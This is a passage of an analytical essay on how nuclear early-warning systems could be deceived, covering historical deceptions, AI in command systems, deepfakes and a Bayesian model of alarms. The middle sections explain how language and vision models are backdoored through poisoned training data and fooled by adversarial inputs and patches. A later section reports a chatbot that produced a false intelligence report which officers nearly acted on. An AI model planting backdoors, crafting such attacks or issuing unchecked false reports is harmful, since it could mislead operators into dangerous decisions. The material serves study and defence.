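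Copies of the code are public and several teams have examined it independently, so the replay function is well established. The damage is less certain. International inspectors' counts suggest that Iran took about a thousand centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009, and Iran's president conceded in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of them, but ordinary breakdowns were also common at Natanz. Journalists citing unnamed officials have attributed the attack to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted it.

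The evidence about Syria is much weaker. On the night of 5–6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria said its air defences had fired on the aircraft, but they did not stop the raid. Within weeks *Aviation Week* reported, citing unnamed American sources, that Israel had used something like an American programme called Suter. According to the magazine, Suter could break into an air-defence network, show the intruder what the enemy's radars were detecting and even let the intruder control them. This report gave rise to the popular story that Israel had made Syrian radar screens show no aircraft.

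Nobody has confirmed this account. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on counter-terrorism, retold the story in his book *Cyber War* (2010) and offered several possible explanations, including a signal beamed into a radar from a drone, a hidden flaw in the software and a tap on a cable. Other writers proposed a secret switch in the radars' microchips. The number of explanations suggests that people were guessing. Israel acknowledged the raid in March 2018 without endorsing any of these explanations. The same magazine had also reported that the Israelis jammed and bombed a radar near the Turkish border, which might account for much of the Syrian failure without any false data.

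If both stories are true, both intruders used false data to hide something rather than to raise an alarm. Hiding is easier because a warning system reports that nothing is happening almost all the time, so an intruder can record as much normal data as he needs. An operator whose screen looks normal also has no reason to check with anyone, whereas a report of two hundred missiles makes everyone check. On the other hand, the concealment at Natanz had to last for months, while a false attack warning would need to last only about ten minutes. Stuxnet proves that intruders can make the screens in an isolated plant differ from reality, but nobody has publicly documented a case in which an intruder used false data to make a government believe it was under attack.

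### Where AI enters nuclear warning

American commanders have said in general terms that they will use AI in nuclear command, but the two statements described here don't mention missile warning. According to Shanahan, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while humans kept authority. According to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said at the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and control and integrating AI.

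Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* summarises an August 2026 speech in which Correll warned that adversaries could use AI to strengthen cyberattacks and speed up targeting in ways that leave commanders less time to decide.

Independent experts describe a slow start for AI in nuclear systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said AI had some use in protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack, and much more in planning and intelligence analysis, including during recent operations in Iran.

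Wehsener and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2023 that AI had been present in nuclear systems since the Cold War. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Wehsener's group counts the automated processing of sensor data as AI, and warning satellites have always needed computers to compare heat signatures with earlier launches. Shanahan means newer systems that learn from data. Only these are open to the attacks described below, and no government has said publicly that it relies on one to decide whether missiles are in flight.

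Governments' promises do not cover warning either. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement would still allow a president to order a launch because a machine had reported an attack. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear-policy analyst, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should also keep humans in control of early warning. According to a Bulgarian summary, Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, one of her worries is that an AI intelligence platform could falsely report that an adversary was mobilising.

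Claims that go further are based on inference. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and commanders' remarks that AI is entering the systems that predict a launch before it happens. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, lists among its topics where AI "is starting to creep into" command and early warning. Neither is an official account, but both may be right. One would expect AI to appear first in prediction, because strategic warning means sifting huge quantities of images, messages and movements.

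Less is known about other countries. Wehsener and colleagues believe that the Russian military uses AI to analyse data for early warning, and that Chinese companies' satellites, some of which process data on board with AI chips, could contribute to warning in future. They also think that Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system also called Dead Hand, probably depends on AI-driven software. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how Perimeter worked. Once an operator had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure. If these pointed to a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, it checked whether its link to the leadership still worked, and passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker only if the link was dead. By this account, Perimeter would be an unpromising target for false launch data, because a deceiver would have had to fake an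 explosion.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning corrupts a model during training. Suppose engineers are training a model to label satellite images of vehicles as "missile launcher" or "lorry". They assemble thousands of correctly labelled images. For each one, a computer compares the model's answer with the label and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. A poisoner adds images of lorries with a distinctive mark on the roof and labels them "missile launcher".

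The model learns to link the mark to the label because this reduces its error on those images. The unmarked lorries still have the right label, so it learns to classify them correctly. It passes its tests because none of the test images contain the mark. Later the poisoner paints the mark on a real lorry, and the model reports a launcher. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the mark its trigger.

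*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the long-standing assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a language model's training data, which would make models trained on very large datasets hard to poison. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the backdoor took hold, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

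The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, though 100 were not enough. The largest model needed no more than the smallest, despite having trained on more than twenty times as much clean text, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In the refusal training, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones they needed.

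The researchers chose gibberish because it was easy to measure during training, and they acknowledge that a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during early training would survive the realistic safety training that companies apply before release. When they gave the German-switching model more clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

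*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies a subtler kind of poisoning and suggests that later training can remove much of its effect. The experimenters planted comments in public discussions that favoured one of two rival answers. When the planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, a small model of 65 million parameters chose the favoured answer 74 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for a clean model. Training the model to follow instructions cut that gain from about 19 percentage points to 7. Larger models, of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15 per cent of the effect. Both findings can be true because a strange trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts what the model learned about it, while a planted opinion competes with the rest of the training data on the subject.

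These results matter most for language models that help to analyse intelligence, because those models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. A model trained on a military archive of sensor recordings is harder to poison, because the attacker would need access to the archive or to a contractor who supplies it. Nobody has shown that Souly and colleagues' result also holds for such models, but if it does, one bad batch of recordings could be enough to poison them, and adding more good data would not help.

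The poisoner must then get the trigger into the live data when he wants the alarm, which still requires doing something in front of the sensor or inside the network. But the forgery is simpler, because the model has learned to treat the trigger as a launch even if it does not resemble one. An officer who checked the raw data would still find no launch, and a radar that sent its reports through different software would not report one.

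### Inputs that mislead a trained model

A deceiver who cannot touch the training data can look for inputs that the finished model will get wrong, called adversarial inputs. A simple model shows why they exist. Suppose the model scores an image by multiplying the brightness of each of its 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A high score means "missile launcher". The deceiver changes every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. A person would barely notice, but every change raises the score, for a total rise of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in many models, a rise of 2 turns a 10 per cent probability of a launcher into 45 per cent.

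Random noise of the same size would move the score by only about 0.02, because the pushes up and down mostly cancel. A sensor could run for centuries without producing a deceiver's input by chance. Testing a model against ordinary noise therefore reveals little about how it will respond to an adversary.

Real models are more complicated than a single sum, but many behave much like one over small changes. A deceiver with access to the model can calculate whether to raise or lower the value of each pixel. The simplest method computes the altered image as *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*), where *x* is the original image, ε is the size of the change and ∇*L* describes how the model's error *L* grows as each pixel changes.

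*SRAW-Attack* (2026) gives results for this method and two refinements of it on images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground by combining echoes collected by a moving antenna and works at night and through cloud. The models had to recognise ten types of vehicle in an American military dataset. With full access to the models, the three methods fooled eight of them between 70 and 73 per cent of the time on average. To do this on a working system, a deceiver would already need to be inside the network to alter the image file.

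A deceiver outside the network has to change the scene that the sensor records. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculated where to put four metal corner reflectors, which send radar waves straight back to their source, on and around a vehicle. They assumed that the deceiver had full access to the AI model but, unlike in earlier designs, did not know the angle from which the radar would look. In their simulations the reflectors fooled the model 69.1 per cent of the time. Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar-imaging system.

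Inputs designed to mislead AI generally work less well in physical tests with ordinary cameras than in digital ones. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patterned patches added digitally to images reduced one detector's average confidence in the objects shown from 0.96 to 0.55 and another's from 0.98 to 0.77. When the experimenters printed the patches and placed them in the real scene, average confidence was 0.88 and 0.93.

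Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success with cars seen from above. In digital images, their best patches cut the detector's score for a car by 85.5 per cent. They then put printed patches on or around three cars and filmed them from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's scores fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of their original values, depending on the light, the car and the position of the patch. The best design in digital images, a set of strips laid around the car, did worse outdoors than a sheet on the roof. Woo and Lee also had full knowledge of the detector, and they filmed from far below the height of a satellite.

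All the physical and simulated tests tried to make a detector miss or mislabel a real object. The mathematics works equally well for creating false detections, so a deceiver could try to make a detector find launchers in an empty lorry park, but that deception is harder to sustain once a human analyst opens the image.

### From the laboratory to missile warning

An attack on an AI model that identifies vehicles in images could distort strategic warning, which draws on many such images. Tactical warning is harder to deceive because a printed pattern cannot imitate a missile's moving plume. A deceiver would have to get inside the network instead.

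No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers can train a warning model only on test launches, smaller wartime missiles and simulations. The model then learns the quirks of the simulations along with the real features of missiles. Lemeire and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with military radar images, which are scarce because they are expensive to collect and governments keep many of them secret. A model trained on few examples tends to memorise their quirks and fail on anything different. A comparable error occurred without machine learning in 1983, when the Soviet satellite system reported missile launches after detecting sunlight on high clouds, which its designers had not allowed for.

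The same secrecy hampers the attacker. Almost all the high success rates above come from experiments in which the attacker had a copy of the model. Without one, he can build a substitute, design an attack against it and hope the real model has the same weakness. He cannot safely rehearse against the real system and, unlike the PALLADIUM team, may have no way to overhear whether the deception worked. A spy or a corrupted supplier could give him the model, which is one reason contractors' security matters as much as the model's robustness.

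AI could do more harm through the way it combines evidence. Suppose that a satellite and a radar each falsely report an attack one time in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so together one time in a million. If both instead feed a single model, and a fault or a poisoned input makes that model report an attack one time in ten thousand whatever the sensors detect, false alarms become about a hundred times more common, and better sensors would not help. The numbers are invented, and an adversary would not strike at random, but the example shows how a shared model can remove the protection that independent sensors provide. Wehsener and colleagues raise the related concern that an analyst or policymaker often receives only the output of fused data, without knowing which data produced it or whether somebody manipulated them.

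People are supposed to catch such errors, but they may trust the machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Shanahan expects it to be worst when leaders are short of time and under extreme stress. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The battery's computer, which nobody had tampered with, had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. An attacker who tricked a model into a similar mistake during a crisis would also benefit from operators having little time to check it.

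People may also trust the machine too little, as Wehsener and colleagues found in a tabletop exercise. The players, who included senior American officials and AI researchers, acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. In successive rounds they decided whether to adopt AI for fusing data, supporting decisions and choosing targets, and how to respond when an adversary attacked those systems. They trusted human sources of advice more than AI ones, though some warned that people also overestimate human intelligence reports. The officials tended to distrust systems they found hard to understand, while the AI researchers asked whether the systems were technically realistic.

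Data poisoning was one of the players' greatest fears, especially when they depended on a single system that combined several streams of data. They often asked how they could know that somebody had not already poisoned it. Some were willing to keep a system running during a crisis to measure its accuracy, but did not want to act on its reports. Wehsener and colleagues concluded that leaders might distrust a system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

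This was one exercise, with invented countries and systems, and the policymakers among the players knew little about AI. People who use such tools daily may well come to trust them more, as the study suggests. But the fear of poisoning could help an adversary who had poisoned nothing. A government that finds traces of an intruder in its warning network must decide whether to ignore the network's reports, and if it ignores them, it may miss a real attack. Some players proposed going back to the last set of data they trusted, but nobody could say whether this was technically possible.

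## Staged preparations, fake provocations and forged messages

A deceiver can raise a false alarm about an attack without breaking into a network or jamming a radar. Strategic warning depends on what an adversary seems to be preparing, and the adversary controls much of what its rivals can observe, including where its troops camp and what its headquarters transmit. But the rivals know this and discount whatever looks staged.

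### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence that states use to judge one another into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one can. An index is evidence that observers believe because it seems tied to what the state can or will do. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile in a political science journal, describes indices as "too costly or too integral" to the actor.

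A government that threatens to invade sends a signal. If it moves field hospitals to the border and calls up reserve surgeons, it provides an index, because few governments would go to that trouble for nothing. An intercepted telephone call can also be an index, even though it is only words, because the speakers did not expect the enemy to hear them.

The encyclopedia entry *Jervis, Robert* equates Jervis's signals and indices with what scholars later called cheap talk (messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody) and costly signals, but the match is loose. A costly signal persuades because a bluffer would not make the sacrifice it requires. An index may require very little sacrifice, and it persuades because the observer thinks the sender cannot control it or has not thought to. Once the sender learns what the observer relies on, he may be able to produce it on purpose. So anyone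 who wants to convince a government that a nonexistent attack is coming has to fake an index.

The best index to fake depends on the audience. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests affect which indicators people find credible, so a country's leaders and its intelligence services will often trust different ones. In the cases she studied, leaders relied on their own impressions of their counterparts, while intelligence services paid most attention to military capabilities. Dummy tanks might therefore convince an intelligence analyst but have little effect on a president, who might be more easily persuaded by a conversation.

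### The army in south-east England

Operation Fortitude, the deception plan that protected the Normandy landings of June 1944, faked indices on a large scale. The Allies wanted Germany to expect the main landing near Calais and another in Norway. They invented most of an army group, supposedly gathering in south-east England under George Patton, an American general the Germans knew well. Radio operators exchanged the messages that such a force would send while training, and workmen moored dummy landing craft in rivers and harbours.

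Double agents told the same story. The British had caught or recruited the German spies in Britain and controlled what they reported. The most valuable was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who sent the Germans reports from 27 imaginary sub-agents.

In late May Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that the Allies had assembled about eighty divisions in Britain and that, after diversionary landings elsewhere, they would make their real attack across the Strait of Dover. The true number was nearer fifty. The Americans had broken the ambassador's cipher and read his report to Tokyo within days, so the deceivers knew before the invasion that Hitler believed them.

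Early on 6 June, with British approval, Garbo tried to warn the Germans that the invasion fleet was coming. The warning came too late to help them but made him look loyal. On 9 June he reported that Normandy was a diversion meant to draw reserves away from Calais. The next day the German command stopped an armoured division in Belgium that it had ordered to Normandy. Historians disagree about how much Garbo's message influenced this decision, because Hitler and several of his generals already expected an attack on Calais, the shortest crossing. Roger Hesketh, who helped run the deception and wrote its official history, gave far more credit to the double agents than to the dummy craft, which German aircraft could seldom get near enough to photograph.

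The spies' false reports seem to have worked better than any other part of the plan. The Germans treated them as an index because they thought the spies were theirs, and they had almost no way to check the reports, since the British controlled nearly all the German agents in Britain. The lie was also fairly easy to tell, because Germany knew that an invasion was coming and had to guess only where and in what strength. Persuading a government at peace that an attack is coming at all would be much harder.

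### Staged attacks as pretexts

On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized the radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border. They broadcast a short message in Polish and left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with Polish sympathies whom the police had arrested the day before. Other SS men attacked a German customs post and left the bodies of concentration-camp prisoners there, dressed in Polish uniforms. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Much of the detail about the radio station raid comes from one man, Alfred Naujocks, who led it and described it in a statement for the Nuremberg tribunal.

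Three months later the Soviet Union announced that Finnish guns had shelled Mainila, a Soviet village near the border, killing four soldiers and wounding nine. Finland replied that its artillery was too far back to reach the village, and that its border guards had observed the firing on the Soviet side. It proposed a joint investigation. Moscow refused, renounced the two countries' non-aggression treaty and invaded on 30 November 1939. Most historians think Soviet forces fired the shells. Pavel Aptekar, a Russian historian, later found that the records of the Soviet units in the area listed no casualties that day.

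Both incidents were aimed at the attacker's own people and soldiers, and at foreign governments as far as they could be persuaded. They were not meant to deceive Poland or Finland, which knew what their own forces had done. Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would supply a propaganda reason for war and that nobody would ask the victor afterwards whether it was true. Britain and France declared war on Germany anyway, and the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union. Both operations were used to justify wars the attackers had already chosen. To cause a war, a false flag has to fool a government that can retaliate, and a third party can arrange that more easily than either rival can.

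Russia tried something similar with a verbal accusation on 23 October 2022. Its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to say that Ukraine was preparing to use a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. The American, British and French governments publicly rejected the claim as transparently false. Slovenia pointed out that one of the photographs Russia had published as evidence was an old Slovenian picture of smoke detectors. International inspectors visited the sites at Ukraine's request and found no sign of such preparations.

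Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, summarises a study of the episode by the analyst Polina Sinovets. She argues that President Putin wanted to justify in advance the possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon, and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river. This is an inference about motive, but if she is right, the claim could work even on governments that did not believe it, because they had to ask why Moscow would prepare such an excuse, and the lie itself became a sign of what Russia might do.

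### The nuclear alert of October 1969

In October 1969 the United States staged a nuclear alert for Soviet intelligence to notice. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered his commanders to carry out a "series of actions" between 13 and 25 October to test their readiness for a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. Commands cut back radio traffic and training flights and kept more bombers ready on the ground. At the end of the month, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew on alert over eastern Alaska.

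President Nixon wanted Soviet leaders to detect these measures without becoming alarmed. According to Burr and Kimball's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002), he did not want the American public or the allies to notice them, and the commanders who carried them out did not know why he had ordered them. Burr and Kimball think he hoped to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make peace. In 1972, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, described the general approach as making the other side "think we might be 'crazy'", according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

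The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2011) reports that the editors of the State Department's official documentary history found no definitive explanation in the classified record. Another suggestion is that Nixon wanted to discourage a Soviet attack on China, since Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that year.

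It is also unclear whether Moscow noticed. The Pentagon looked for signs of a reaction, but the National Security Archive says there is little declassified evidence that the Soviets paid attention. They may have thought Nixon was bluffing, and they did not change their policy on Vietnam. On 20 October, in the middle of the alert, the Soviet ambassador told Nixon that Moscow was ready to begin talks on limiting nuclear arms, and the two governments announced the talks five days later. Moscow would probably have behaved differently if it had feared an American strike. Soviet intelligence may still have detected the alert, and Soviet leaders may have chosen to say nothing.

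The plan undermined itself, because measures mild enough to cause no alarm look much like an ordinary exercise. Nobody told the Soviets what they were supposed to conclude, and intercepting American communications might not have helped them, because the officers could only have repeated their orders or guessed at the reason for them. Fortitude's planners, in contrast, had given the Germans both the evidence and an agent to interpret it.

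### Operation RYAN and the war scare of 1983

Twelve years after Nixon's alert, the Soviet Union began to search systematically for the kind of activity he had staged. The KGB worked with Soviet military intelligence to watch for a surprise attack, in an operation called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In February 1983 the KGB sent its London office a list of things to look for. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for British intelligence, copied the list and later published it with the historian Christopher Andrew.

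The KGB believed that a government planning a nuclear war would have to make preparations it could not hide. It told its officers in London to count the cars and lighted windows at government buildings at night and to watch for the evacuation of officials' families. They were to check whether hospitals were collecting more blood and whether the price paid to donors had risen, although British donors were not paid. They were also to watch church leaders and bankers, whom the KGB expected the government to consult beforehand. By the mid-1980s, a version of the list shared with East Germany had grown to nearly 300 indicators.

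Each item was supposed to be an index, but none measured intent. A ministry's lights may be on because of a budget deadline or because the cleaners are working. Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues did not believe the West was about to attack, but reported what the KGB had asked for because that was safer than arguing. Headquarters then treated their reports as confirmation. According to a 1990 American review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, the KGB also ran a computer model that compared Soviet with American power. The model set American power at 100 and treated 60 as a safe level for the Soviet Union. By 1984 it put Soviet power at 45.

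From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO staffs practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The exercise used new message formats and periods of radio silence, and the staffs moved through simulated stages of alert up to general war. Gordievsky reported that KGB headquarters sent its offices urgent messages wrongly stating that American bases had gone on alert. The 1990 review found that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had raised their readiness, some of them with nuclear weapons.

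Historians still argue about how frightened Soviet leaders were. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Moscow did not see a real danger of imminent war. The 1990 review criticised that judgment and said the United States might unknowingly have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". More recently the historian Simon Miles has argued that the Soviet leadership never expected an attack that November. RYAN's effect is hard to isolate, since Soviet generals had their own reasons to distrust a large nuclear exercise. But the programme ensured that KGB officers around the world were looking for evidence of an attack and had an incentive to find some.

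RYAN could also have let an adversary set off an alarm, because anyone who obtained its fixed list of indicators would know what to fake. Suppose a service watches 20 indicators, each with a one-in-ten chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any week, independently of the others. It raises an alarm if at least eight appear in the same week, which would happen by chance about once in 46 years. If an adversary gets the list and fakes the six easiest indicators by leaving lights on, filling car parks and holding a blood drive, only two of the other 14 need to appear by chance. The probability of that is about 42 per cent in any given week.

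The numbers are invented, and real indicators are not independent, because a holiday or a crisis changes many of them at once. But the example shows why the number of matching indicators is poor evidence once the list has leaked. An adversary preparing a real attack could also avoid whatever was on the list. Keeping the list secret would help, but British intelligence obtained this one almost at once.

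No public evidence shows that anyone manipulated RYAN. The known effect of Gordievsky's reports was to persuade British ministers, and later some American officials, that Soviet fears might be genuine, which gave them a reason to be more careful. The United States had also been trying to unsettle Soviet forces, however. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, described a programme of naval and air operations close to Soviet borders, beginning in 1981, in which aircraft flew towards Soviet airspace and turned back at the last moment. American planners wanted to make Soviet leaders uncertain and to learn how Soviet defences reacted. The operations created false signs of war, although the planners were not working from the KGB's list and do not seem to have wanted the Soviet Union to think that a war had begun.

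### Forged news and deepfakes

A forger can now reach a minister directly. In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister, named as Moshe Ya'alon, threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Ya'alon had left that office in May. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry then said that the story was fictitious. There are no reports that Pakistan moved any forces. Asif had treated a website's story about a threat as the threat itself, though a quick check would have shown that the story was false.

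AI has since made it much easier to forge a particular person's appearance and voice. Several of these forgeries, called deepfakes, have appeared in conflicts involving nuclear powers, most of them aimed at the public. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes nuclear weapons why AI regulation can't wait* describes the two countries watching each other through a fog of AI-generated half-truths. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, boasted about his air force in the Senate by unknowingly quoting a fake British newspaper front page.

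Forgers have also targeted officials. In the summer of 2025 someone used an AI imitation of the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact foreign ministers, a member of Congress and a state governor through the messaging service Signal. According to The Cipher Brief's *Deepfakes and the War on Trust*, the messages drew a few responses. There is no public report that the impostor obtained anything or changed a decision. This attempt deserves more attention than the viral videos because a private message from a known colleague is much closer to an index than a clip on social media.

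During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a video appeared to show the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire. Particle.news' *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln* reports that the news agency AFP traced it to an AI-generated clip posted the previous August, and traced a second video to footage of a 2020 fire aboard another American ship. US Central Command published photographs of the undamaged carrier. The videos could have deceived other governments, though not the American one, which was in contact with its ship. None of those other governments is known to have acted on the videos.

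The one recent case in which false AI-generated material is known to have set armed forces in motion was an accident. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes how American forces received a false intelligence report in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' summary of the story, *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii had asked a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion, which the analyst then used AI to turn into a standard intelligence report.

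Officers who received the report treated it like any other. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air when officials looked again and discovered how the report had been written. One source said the report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) suggests that the incident could have led to human extinction, which goes far beyond the evidence. The sources are anonymous, the Pentagon did not comment, and China might have responded to the boarding of a merchant ship with only a protest. But a chatbot's false claim did reach an operation in progress, because officers took the standard format of an intelligence report as a sign that somebody had checked the facts.

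Nobody planted that error, but the chatbot drew partly on public sources, so a deceiver could cause a similar one by putting a forged shipping document where such a tool would find it. The deceiver would not need to fool an officer. There is no public record of anyone having done this, but the record is probably incomplete, because governments that were deceived have little reason to announce it and some may not know.

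### Dumbacher's warning

Erin Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 29 December 2025) makes the most direct case that forged material could lead to a nuclear launch. She writes that officials checking an alarm might look beyond satellite data to foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media, where they could encounter a deepfake. One could also reach the US president on his own phone. Because he can order a launch alone and would have only minutes to decide, a fake that went undetected for those minutes might be enough to cause one. Dumbacher suggests that a leader who had just watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on American allies.

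She would keep AI out of early warning altogether, because officials might also defer to an AI system that wrongly reported an attack. She wants intelligence agencies to label any machine-generated material, as the agency that analyses American satellite imagery already does.

The main weakness of Dumbacher's argument is that the fakes it cites failed. Dumbacher cites a March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and a fake 2023 broadcast in which Putin seemed to announce a full mobilisation. Zelensky answered with a video of his own, and no Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake. The Kremlin denied the broadcast the same day. In each case the real leader was alive and able to deny the fake, which will usually be true of a deepfake about a current crisis.

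A deepfake also does not affect the sensors. If a president saw a video of Putin declaring war, NORAD's officers could still tell him that no satellite had detected a launch. The fake could do harm only by changing how he interpreted something the sensors had actually detected. Her missile test is an example, but tracking would show within minutes where the missile was heading. A Chinese exercise would be easier to misjudge, but it would not give him a reason to launch nuclear weapons within ten minutes.

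Governments can judge whether a video is genuine without relying on how it looks. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to tell from real recordings, but argues for institutional safeguards rather than software. An official who receives a strange message can telephone the supposed sender or ask an agency with its own sources. This is sound advice, but it depends on officials following it, and it may not help when the message comes from their own institution, as it did for the officers who acted on the report about the Chinese ship.

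Dumbacher's example of a false report of mobilisation is more convincing. A government that believed the report would have days to check it, but in that time it could also begin preparations of its own, which the other side would detect. By the time the error was discovered, both armies might really be mobilising. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of security and technology, describes three hypothetical scenarios in which AI contributes to nuclear escalation by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and confusing the messages that nuclear states send one another. Lin (2026), in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, lists provocative language, misleading truths and distraction among the causes of trouble, along with falsehood.

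Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could help cause a nuclear war even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. It could flood leaders with information in a crisis, speed up escalation and reinforce their existing blind spots. On this view, a president's ability to pick out the few reports that matter is more important than whether any one video is fake. Such a flood would also weaken the defence that saved Zelensky, because leaders used to fakes might not believe a genuine message from a rival trying to call off a crisis.

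## What an alarm is worth to a rational receiver who knows it may be faked

Leaders who know an alarm may be fake can err by believing a fake one or dismissing a real one. To choose sensibly, they need to know how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm each mistake would do. They can calculate the probability with Bayes' rule. The numbers below are illustrative, and some are far too pessimistic for peacetime.

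### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose a state faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack on any given day. Its warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, but about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years, it also produces an accidental false alarm convincing enough to survive every check. Over a million days, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and produce about 100 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm is real is therefore 990 out of about 1,090, or 0.91.

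If an adversary also fakes an equally convincing alarm on 1 day in 1,000, that adds about 1,000 false alarms over the same million days. Only 990 of about 2,090 alarms are then real, so the probability that an alarm is real falls to 0.47. An alarm looks the same on the officers' screens as it did before, but it is now slightly more likely to be false than real.

If engineers then eliminate every accidental error, they remove 100 false alarms but leave the 1,000 deliberate ones. The probability that an alarm is real rises only to 0.50 (990 of about 1,990).

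In general, let *p* be the daily chance of attack, *d* the share of attacks that the system detects, *a* the daily chance of an accidental false alarm and *m* the daily chance of a manufactured one. Ignoring the rare days on which an accident and a deception coincide, the probability that an alarm is real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)(*a* + *m*)).

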